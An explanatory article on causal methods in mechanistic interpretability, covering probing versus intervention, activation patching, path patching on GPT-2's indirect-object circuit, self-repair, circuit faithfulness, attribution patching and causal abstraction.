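# Causal methods for explaining and controlling neural networks, and for bounding their influence

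## What makes an explanation of a neural network causal?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple numerical steps. Engineers choose the form of the steps, and training on examples sets the constants in them, called weights. Engineers can look up every weight and still not know how the network writes a grammatical sentence or why it refuses a request. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to answer such questions by studying the network's internal computations. Many of their methods are causal experiments in which they change a number inside the network while it runs, let the rest of the computation proceed by its usual rules, and compare the output with that of an ordinary run. Researchers also use such changes to control what a network does. Separate work applies causal reasoning to whole AI systems to find ways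 to limit their effect on the outside world.

An explanation is causal when it predicts the effect of changing something inside the network. "This unit is active on plural nouns" describes a pattern in ordinary runs, whereas "This unit makes the verb plural" also applies to runs in which someone has forced the unit to another value, and such a run can prove the claim wrong.

### The parts of a transformer

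Most of the experiments concern the transformer, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. The standard version of BERT, an early transformer language model, uses 768 numbers per token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes weights over the tokens in the text and brings in information from them in those proportions. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately.

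Heads and MLPs add their results to the vector and leave in place what was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the vector after layer $\ell$ as a running sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $\text{Attn}_k$ is the combined output of the heads in layer $k$, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is the output of that layer's MLP. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Every head and MLP takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. After the last layer, the model turns the final sum into a probability for each possible token.

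To choose "is" over "are" in "The author that the teachers admire is happy", the model has to match the verb to the singular "author" rather than to the nearer noun "teachers". Only attention moves information between positions, so one or more heads must carry information about "author" towards the verb. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can subtract one head's output and run the later layers on the remainder. The change in the final vector will usually differ from the subtracted amount, since the later heads and MLPs receive a different input.

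### A causal model with every equation in view

A structural causal model is a set of variables, with fixed functions that compute some of them from others. Variables that the model computes are endogenous, and those whose values come from outside the model are exogenous. An experimenter can intervene on any variable. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) defines an intervention, written $do(X := x)$, as replacing the equation for $X$ with an assignment of the value $x$. The variables that depend on $X$ are then recomputed using this value.

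Neural networks fit this definition without any forcing. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small one as

$$H_1 = f_1(X), \quad H_2 = f_2(H_1), \quad Y = f_3(H_2)$$

with the input $X$ exogenous and the activations $H_1$ and $H_2$ and the output $Y$ endogenous. Setting one neuron in $H_2$ to zero is an intervention, and so is activation patching, in which the researcher copies in a value from a run on another input. For a fixed input and a fixed intervention the result is fully determined. An epidemiologist has to infer the equations from data; here they are sitting in a file.

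A network's activations explain very little on their own. A ten-token sentence in BERT produces about 92,000 residual-stream values across the twelve layers, not counting the values inside the attention heads and MLPs. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) accepts that the network's computation graph is the full causal graph, but says it is too large to interpret directly. Testing neurons one at a time does not shrink the graph. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) observes that intervening on a single neuron reveals a link to every neuron downstream, which only reproduces the architecture.

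The individual variables are also hard to interpret. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) cites a neuron in an image classifier that responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. Many researchers therefore work with directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of neurons and can also serve as variables to intervene on. They want an explanation to be a much smaller causal model that can still be used to correctly answer a chosen set of questions about the large one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls such an explanation a surrogate model.

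### Predicting an output and affecting it

A network with three internal units is enough to show why interventions are needed. Suppose it counts the objects in a picture that has room for one on the left and one on the right. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 if there is an object in the place and 0 if there is none. The units and the output are

$$A = x_1 + x_2, \quad B = x_1, \quad C = x_2, \quad Y = 0 \cdot A + B + C$$

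| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | A | B | C | Output Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Unit A matches the output in every row, so anyone who recorded activations and looked for where the network stores the count would pick A. If the four pictures are equally common, the best guess at the count from unit B alone is right only half the time.

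For the picture with one object on the left, the output is 1. The intervention $do(A := 2)$ leaves it at $0 \cdot 2 + 1 + 0 = 1$, as would setting A to any other value, because the weight on A is zero. The intervention $do(B := 0)$ lowers the output to 0. In the table, the average output in rows where A equals 2 is 2. When an experimenter sets A to 2 in all four rows, the average output is 1, the same as with no intervention.

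For B, the average output is 1.5 both in the rows where B is 1 and when an experimenter sets B to 1. This agreement depends on the pictures. If objects only came in pairs, the output would always be 2 when B was 1. Setting B to 1 would still give an average of 1.5, because C would keep the value the picture gave it.

A probe is a classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. A probe trained on A would score 100%, which shows that the information is decodable, meaning that it can be recovered from the activation. This accuracy does not show that the network uses the information, and in this example it does not.

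*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) found the same mismatch in a vision transformer trained to count black shapes. In the final layers, probes on the tokens for image patches containing objects recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those tokens' activations with ones from an image with a different count left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, but replacing a single object's activation could flip the answer from 1 to 2. Huang and Chang suggest, as a preliminary explanation, that by the final layers attention has stopped carrying information from the object patches to the summary token that drives the prediction. They tested 20 sets of images on one trained network, which is enough to show that the mismatch occurs but gives little evidence of how common it is.

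Probes can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a probe that predicted the sentiment of film-review sentences better than chance from a BERT with random weights. As a safeguard, Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from that of the first. A large difference is evidence that the network encodes the property, but it doesn't show whether later layers use it.

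Probes can still be useful. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke the direction of a probe for true and false statements into simpler features, then removed some of them from the model. Removing features chosen for both their alignment with the probe and their activity changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as removing features chosen for alignment alone. The probe therefore helped identify candidate features, but an intervention was needed to determine which ones affected behaviour. Prediction may be enough for a monitor that only has to raise an alarm. Barez and colleagues describe simple probes that almost perfectly identified the inputs that triggered a hidden behaviour.

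### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. According to his *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Subject–verb agreement is a convenient behaviour to apply these levels to. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) describes the usual test, which a model passes if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

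**Association.** A probe can test whether a model's activations differ between sentences with singular and plural subjects. If it succeeds, a researcher can say that number is decodable at that layer and can use the activations to predict which verb will come. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn against concluding that the layer computes the behaviour, because an earlier layer might affect both the activations and the output by separate routes. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a version of this problem in Pythia-70M, a small language model in which more features mark plural nouns than affect the verb.

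**Intervention.** Does changing the activations change the verb? Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tested this in BERT. They trained a linear probe to tell singular from plural subjects, took its direction, erased that direction from the data and trained another probe, until they had up to eight perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_k$. They then moved each activation vector $h$ along all of them:

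$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j b_j$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the vector's coordinate along $b_j$. With $\alpha = 1$ the coordinates become zero, which should erase the number. With $\alpha = 2$ they change sign, which should turn singular into plural and the reverse.

BERT conjugated 91.7% of the test verbs correctly before the intervention. After the intervention was applied to every position at layer 8, it got 84.6% of them wrong. Erasing grammatical number would have left BERT guessing, with an error rate of around 50%, so the intervention had replaced the number with its opposite. The directions also seem to be specific to number, because moving words other than nouns and verbs along them did not harm BERT's predictions of those words, whereas moving the words along eight random directions severely harmed the predictions. However, the strongest results come from $\alpha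 = 5$, which multiplies each coordinate by −4, possibly moving it further out than any ordinary sentence would.

The same experiments show that interventional evidence supports only a claim about a particular change, made at a particular place, over a particular set of sentences. Changing only the subject's position at layer 8 lowered accuracy only to 57.5%. In sentences such as "The author that admires the teachers is happy", where "admires" also reveals that the author is singular, changing the subject alone had no effect. At layers 10 to 12, even changing every position had no effect when the directions were derived from the subject's position. When Hao and Linzen derived them from the verb's position instead, an intervention at layer 12 cut accuracy to 7.6%, so the earlier null result came from the choice of position and did not show that the last layers ignore number.

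A **counterfactual** question is about what would have happened in a particular case. For example, BERT wrote "is" in this sentence, but would it have written "are" if those coordinates had been reversed? The average result cannot answer this, because about 15% of the verbs were still correct after the intervention. Answering it requires first inferring the exogenous values in that case, then intervening while holding them fixed. The first step matters in the counting network, where an output of 1 could come from an object on the left or on the right. If B had been 0, the output would have been 0 in one case and still 1 in the other.

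Counterfactuals are usually the hardest level to reach. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) notes that they require knowledge of the underlying deterministic relationships. Nobody can rerun a patient's illness to test a counterfactual, but a neural network's equations and input are known, so a researcher can rerun the network on the same sentence with the change made.

Joshi and colleagues nonetheless call counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too strong when the claim specifies which activations are changed and how, but it has more force when the claim is about a concept. "Had the model taken the author to be plural" does not specify a change to any particular activations, so somebody has to show that reversing eight coordinates makes the model treat the author as plural and changes nothing else. Hao and Linzen's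 check on other words helps to show this, though it rules out only some of the alternatives.

### Influence inside the network and outside it

Everything so far concerns component influence, the causal effect of an internal component, such as a neuron, an attention head or a direction, on the network's output. System influence is the causal effect of a whole AI system's outputs on the world outside it, for example on what its users believe or on the state of the computers it operates. One can be large when the other is small. For example, a head that determines whether the network outputs "is" or "are" has a large component influence, but the choice of verb may have no effect outside the system.

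Causal claims about a network's internals and about its influence on the world require different evidence. Inside the network, a researcher can repeat any run with one value changed, limited mainly by computing time. Outside it, the variables include people, institutions and other machines. The equations governing them are unknown, and researchers cannot observe what would have happened in the same world if the system had produced no output. Any estimate of the system's influence therefore depends on a model of the world or on assumptions about it.

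Both kinds of influence are nonetheless facts about interventions. People study them in the hope of explaining behaviour, controlling it and bounding a system's influence, and these goals also concern interventions. Explaining a behaviour by a component means saying how the behaviour would change if the component changed. Control means choosing a change for the effect it will have. A bound on influence is a claim that none of a system's available outputs would move some quantity in the world by more than a stated amount. The zero weight on unit A limits A's effect on the count in this way, and measuring how well A predicts the count would not have revealed that limit.

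## How does activation patching work, and what does it measure?

Activation patching is the standard way to measure how much a component influences a network's output. It runs the network on one input but replaces the component's activation with the one it had on a second input. If the two inputs differ in only one respect, any change in the output comes from the information the component carries about that difference. Setting the activation to zero also measures influence, but an activation can carry several kinds of information, and zeroing removes all of them.

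### Two prompts and three runs

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, illustrate the method with a model that completes sentences about landmarks.

1. Run the model on a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save (or cache) its activations. The model answers "Paris".
2. Run it on a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The model answers "Rome".
3. Run the target prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the residual stream at one layer and one token, with the value from the source prompt. The later layers compute as usual from the altered value.

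If the answer moves towards "Paris", the overwritten activation carried information about the landmark that later layers use. Researchers usually repeat the third run for every layer and position, or for every attention head, to map where the information travels.

The components that activation patching identifies depend on which two prompts are compared. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate where the model represents the language, but might not locate where it recalls the fact. Patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden would miss the components that make the model answer with a country's name, because they do the same thing in both runs.

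Activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, which splits a cause's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. Jesse Vig and colleagues applied this analysis to language models in 2020 to study gender bias. They swapped a pronoun such as "she" for "he" and measured each attention head's indirect effect, the part of the swap's effect on the output that passed through that head.

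Researchers also have to choose a number to represent the output. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. The usual metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it because the residual stream is a sum, so a head's contribution changes the logit difference by roughly the same amount whatever the other heads have contributed. Probabilities are less consistent, since adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

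In most experiments one prompt, called clean, produces the behaviour under study, and the other, called corrupted, does not. This allows researchers to rescale the logit difference (LD) to the fraction of the behaviour that a patch recovers:

$$\text{fraction recovered} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The logit difference can mislead when a patch simply damages the model. On the corrupted prompt, the model often strongly favours the wrong answer, so damage that makes its predictions less confident overall also raises the logit difference. Looking at the two logits separately usually reveals the damage.

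### Noising and denoising

Patching can go in two directions. In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and restores one component to its clean value to see whether the behaviour returns. In noising, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and sets one component to its corrupted value to see whether this breaks the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to show how noising and denoising can give different results. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising the head, the neuron or the representation of "Peace" breaks the completion. Denoising the head alone doesn't restore "Prize", because the neuron still doesn't receive "Peace". Denoising the neuron alone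 does, because its clean value already reflects both words.

Noising tests whether a component is necessary when the rest of the network is clean. Denoising tests whether it is sufficient when the rest is corrupted, and a component can pass either test but fail the other.

### Tracing a circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used these methods to explain a whole behaviour in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. On 100,000 such sentences, the logit for the right name exceeded the logit for the repeated name by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. To corrupt the prompts, Wang and colleagues replaced the names in each sentence with three unrelated ones,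 so that no name occurred twice.

Ordinary patching could not show them how the heads connect. As *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) explains, if A affects B both directly and through C, then changing A reveals only the total effect. To isolate the direct part, an experimenter has to change only the value that A passes to B. Wang and colleagues call their version of this path patching. To measure a sender head's direct effect on a receiver, they

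1. ran the model on the clean and the corrupted prompt and saved both sets of activations;
2. ran the clean prompt with the sender at its corrupted value and all other heads frozen at their clean values, and recorded what the receiver would have computed;
3. ran the clean prompt once more with only the receiver changed, to the recorded value, and measured the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads blocks every route through them, but the MLPs stay unfrozen, so an effect that runs through an MLP still counts as direct. Path patching also takes more compute. Patching each head of GPT-2 small takes 144 extra runs per pair of prompts, whereas path patching takes up to two for each sender-receiver pair, and the model has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Wang and colleagues avoided testing most of these pairs by starting at the output and working backwards, looking only for heads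 that affected the ones they had already found.

They arrived at a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy the first "John" to the position after it |
| Induction | 4 | Use that copy to detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Look from the second "John" to the first and record its position |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry this to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
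| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Do some of the name movers' work when those are missing |

Wang and colleagues also used patching to find out what the S-inhibition heads transmit. When they replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on sentences that had different names in the same places, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When they instead used sentences in which the first "John" and "Mary" had swapped places, it fell to −0.99, meaning that the model now gave "John" a higher logit than "Mary". So the heads mostly transmit the repeated name's position, and to a lesser extent which name it is, two signals that no single pair of prompts could have separated.

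The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model picks out "John" because it occurs twice, a second "Mary" should cause errors. With an extra sentence about Mary, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally and 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit. The circuit leaves out the MLPs, although knocking out all the MLPs after the first layer makes the model fail at the task.

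### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the heads that write the answer, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads were now writing the name. They selected eight of these as backup name movers, using a cut-off they call arbitrary.

Researchers call this self-repair, and it makes components look less important than they are. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that removing the name movers lowered a logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. They also prove that a backup which does nothing in the intact network can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it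 alone. Their remedy is to ablate every candidate head $u$ twice, with the primary set $S$ present and with it removed, and to compare the size of the effects:

$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ without } S \;-\; \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ with } S$$

This score ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single-head ablation and 50% for guessing. The score works only if the researcher already knows which primary set to remove. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the rate to about 40%.

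"Backup" suggests a part that switches on in an emergency. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of these parts are always active and normally work against the component that the researcher removes. They varied the signal of a main component in steps, from its normal strength ($\lambda = 1$) through none ($\lambda = 0$) to fully reversed ($\lambda = -1$), and measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later part $r$ to the answer:

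$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, $r$ acts as a counterweight to the main component. Removing the main component also removes this opposition, so the output recovers without anything switching on. An emergency switch would produce a flat line followed by a rise. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judging whether statements are true, 68 of 81 parts had a slope reliably different from zero, and straight lines fitted to the responses at three strengths predicted the responses at strengths in between. In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach fit the law, all as counterweights.

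Other measurements support this for only some heads. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found that one negative name mover lowered the logit difference by 1.25 when the name movers were present but raised it by 0.27 when they were removed, as a counterweight would. But three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so they barely act as backups. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports two kinds of response in Pythia-410M, another small language model. As the experimenters removed ten heads that retrieve information from the text, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress the predicted token almost stopped suppressing it. Self-repair therefore probably involves several mechanisms, and the eight heads that Wang and colleagues grouped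 together need not share one.

### Circuit faithfulness

A researcher who has proposed a circuit can test it by noising everything outside it at once. Circuit faithfulness is the degree to which the behaviour survives. Wang and colleagues replaced each outside head's activation with its average over corrupted prompts of the same template, which preserves the information that the head is passing on a name but not which name. Writing $F(M)$ for the average logit difference of the full model and $F(C)$ for that of the circuit, they measured

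$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46$$

This is 13% of the model's 3.56, so they describe the circuit as achieving 87% of the model's performance.

High faithfulness does not mean that the circuit is complete. If a network contains two identical mechanisms and either suffices, a circuit with one of them is perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore also required the circuit and the model to stay similar after the loss of any set $K$ of the circuit's components:

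$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

Nobody can check this in full, since 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets. Random subsets gave small differences, but the circuit failed the test when a search for bad cases found subsets with differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. Leaving out heads that lower the logit difference can make a circuit look better, which is one reason some researchers compare full output distributions using KL divergence.

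*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that this same circuit's score is also highly sensitive to the ablation method, including whether the experimenter ablates whole heads or the connections between them. A circuit's size also depends on the score required. For one conventionally trained model on the same task, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) found that the circuit needed 1,000 connections to reach 85% faithfulness, 4,000 for 90% and 16,000 for 95%. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the ablation method, metric and prompts used.

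### Estimating patching effects from gradients

Patching components one at a time is affordable for 144 heads but expensive for tens of thousands of finer features. Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate. If patching would change an activation from $h$ to $h'$, the estimated change in the metric $Y$ is

$$Y(h') - Y(h) \approx \nabla_h Y \cdot (h' - h)$$

The gradient $\nabla_h Y$ gives the rate at which the metric changes with each number in $h$. One backward pass, the same computation used to get gradients during training, computes this gradient for every activation. The researcher needs only that pass and one ordinary run on each prompt, however many components there are.

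The estimate would be exact if the metric changed at a constant rate from $h$ to $h'$. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error into a dominant quadratic term and a smaller remainder. The quadratic term is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $\delta = h' - h$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. Correcting for this term takes only one more gradient-like computation.

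Attention weights can produce much larger errors. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its score rises by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. If a head gives a token a weight of 0.001, raising the token's score by 6.9 increases the weight to about 0.5. Extrapolating from the gradient at the starting point gives a weight of only about 0.008, so attribution patching would greatly underestimate a change that redirects half of the head's attention.

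The accuracy of attribution patching varies from model to model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and exact effects in $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that controls robots, and found no significant correlation between them (rank correlation 0.097). For one type of change to the input, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, but exact patching gave a negative one. A sensible approach is to use attribution patching to shortlist components, then patch those exactly.

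*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reviews several corrections and cautions that even accurate estimates of separate effects do not guarantee a faithful combined circuit. For example, Gong and colleagues found that attribution patching ranked the backup heads slightly better than exact single-head ablation did, though both did poorly. When they applied an improved gradient method with and without the name movers and compared the results, it did almost as well as exact ablation under the same comparison. The backup heads had therefore been missed mainly because their effects were measured only in the intact network, and the approximation contributed little.

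### The interaction term

Noising and denoising would agree if every component added a fixed amount to the output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive exactly how they differ when this is not so. Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted one, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ the output when the model runs on the clean prompt with component $M$ at its corrupted value. Denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE), and noising measures what they call the natural indirect effect (NIE):

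$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

The difference between them is the interaction (INT):

$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}$$

The interaction is how much the component's effect grows when the rest of the network is clean instead of corrupted. In the simplest examples, the component and the rest of the network each send 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and a logic gate combines the two signals into the output.

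| Gate | $Y(a)$ | $Y(a', M(a))$ | $Y(a, M(a'))$ | $Y(a')$ | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Denoising misses the component behind the AND gate, and noising misses the one behind the OR gate. Which effect counts as "pure" depends on which prompt serves as the baseline, so the word doesn't mean that denoising gives the true effect and noising a contaminated one. Swapping the clean and corrupted labels turns the noising experiment into the denoising one with its sign reversed, and the interaction stays the same. Judea Pearl's original definition of the natural indirect effect matches the quantity that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call pure.

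In real models, the two measures' rankings of components can be nearly identical or nearly unrelated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of several models by each measure and computed the correlation between the rankings. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word. For the indirect-object task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. The three-name version gave a correlation of 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 XL, the correlation was 0.10 for a task about which year comes later.

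The size of the interaction depends on how far apart the prompts are and on how curved the later computation is. If $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\Psi$ the function from the residual stream to the metric, then

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

The last factor is the largest curvature of $\Psi$ in the region between the runs. If $\Psi$ is linear there, the interaction is zero however far apart the runs are. The bound also explains why Vig and colleagues saw little difference between the two measures. Their prompts differed in a single pronoun, which keeps $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ small. Some benchmarks have almost no interactions. In 99 of 129 small transformers that researchers had compiled from hand-written programs, every interaction was below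 0.00001, so a method's success on such networks is weak evidence that it works on trained ones.

Ranking heads by the pure effect would not solve the problem, as the indirect-object circuit illustrates. The table gives averages over 1,000 prompt pairs, and the brackets show each head's rank among all 144 heads. Head 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Class | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
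| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |

Noising ranks name mover 9.6 near the bottom, even though restoring it alone helps the right answer more than restoring any other head except 9.9. Denoising shows little effect from most of the heads that detect the repeated name. The corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so restoring a signal about which name to avoid cannot help the model predict "Mary" rather than "John". These heads matter only when the rest of the network has the clean names.

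Choosing more similar prompts makes the noising and denoising rankings agree, but both methods can then miss the same heads. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, noising leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including the one that ranks second in the table. Agreement between the two methods is therefore not evidence that they have found the whole circuit. The pure effect also varies widely across prompts, with a standard deviation larger than the absolute value of its mean for 22 of the 26 heads.

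Components interact too, so their separate scores do not add up to the effect of patching them as a group. In the circuit for comparing years, ablating one early MLP lowered the metric by 0.374 and ablating another lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of the two, because each had partly made up for the loss of the other. Interactions also affect faithfulness scores, which come from ablating a large group at once. In GPT-2 small, giving the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit their corrupted values lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but doing this to all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 once the circuit is ablated. A faithfulness test ablates these heads only while the circuit is intact, so it does not measure the second effect.

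## When does a network implement a simpler algorithm?

Patching can show that a head affects the answer without showing what its activation represents. Wang and colleagues treated an activation as a variable in a simpler algorithm when they concluded that the S-inhibition heads transmit a name's position. The theory of causal abstraction makes such claims precise. It defines a network as implementing an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the corresponding activations in the network always have corresponding effects.

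### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

The simpler procedure, called the high-level model, is a structural causal model with a few variables that a person can understand. An alignment map assigns a group of network activations to each variable and specifies which activation values correspond to each value of the variable.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the theory to say what it takes for any physical system to carry out a computation, and they give a small example. Their algorithm takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two are equal, checks whether the last two are equal, then checks whether those two results are equal. Their network performs the first check with two units:

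$$H_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad H_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$$

Both units are 0 when the inputs are equal. Otherwise, one of them is 1, and which one depends on which input is larger. The alignment map translates $H_1 = H_2$ as "equal" and anything else as "unequal", so it discards the information about which input was larger. For the map to be correct, setting the units to (1, 0) or to (0, 1) must lead to the same answer, since the algorithm represents both as "unequal". Four units in the next layer have no counterpart in the algorithm.

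In general, let $N$ be the network, $A$ the algorithm and $\tau$ the alignment map. If $i$ is an intervention on the network and $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm, then $A$ is a causal abstraction of $N$ when

$$\tau(N_i(x)) = A_{\omega(i)}(\tau(x))$$

for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ that has a counterpart in the algorithm. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same values as translating the input and intervening on the algorithm.

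Researchers have proposed several versions of this definition. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extends it to variables that share neurons, which older versions did not allow. Lorenz and Tull (*Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, 2026) see no consensus on which version suits which situation, and they propose a stricter one. It requires each step of the algorithm to match its own part of the network, while the usual definition compares only the results of interventions.

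### Interchange-intervention accuracy

Suppose a network adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. A researcher thinks it first computes $S = x + y$ and then adds $z$, and that a certain group of activations holds $S$. She picks a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, $S$ is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. Running the algorithm on the base with the source's value of $S$ gives $S + z = 9 + 3 = 12$.

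She then makes the same swap in the network by copying the chosen activations from the source run into the base run. If the network outputs 12, its output matches the algorithm's. If it still outputs 6, the swap had no effect on the answer. An output of 15, the source's own total, would suggest that the activations hold the whole sum. This is ordinary activation patching, except that the algorithm predicts the exact output.

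A single agreement is weak evidence. If the activations actually held $x + z$, the swap would give 4 + 2 + 6, which is also 12. Other pairs of inputs can tell the two possibilities apart:

| Base | Source | Output if the activations hold $x + y$ | Output if they hold $x + z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 3) | 12 | 9 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (2, 1, 7) | 6 | 11 |
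| (4, 5, 6) | (1, 2, 3) | 9 | 9 |

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the fraction of pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap. For a set $D$ of base inputs $b$ and source inputs $s$,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[N_{S \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{S \leftarrow s}(b)\right]$$

where $S \leftarrow s$ means giving $S$, or the activations aligned with it, the value from the source run, and the bracket counts 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. If the activations really held $x + z$, the researcher's hypothesis would score 50% on these four pairs. It would score 100% if she had tested only the first and last.

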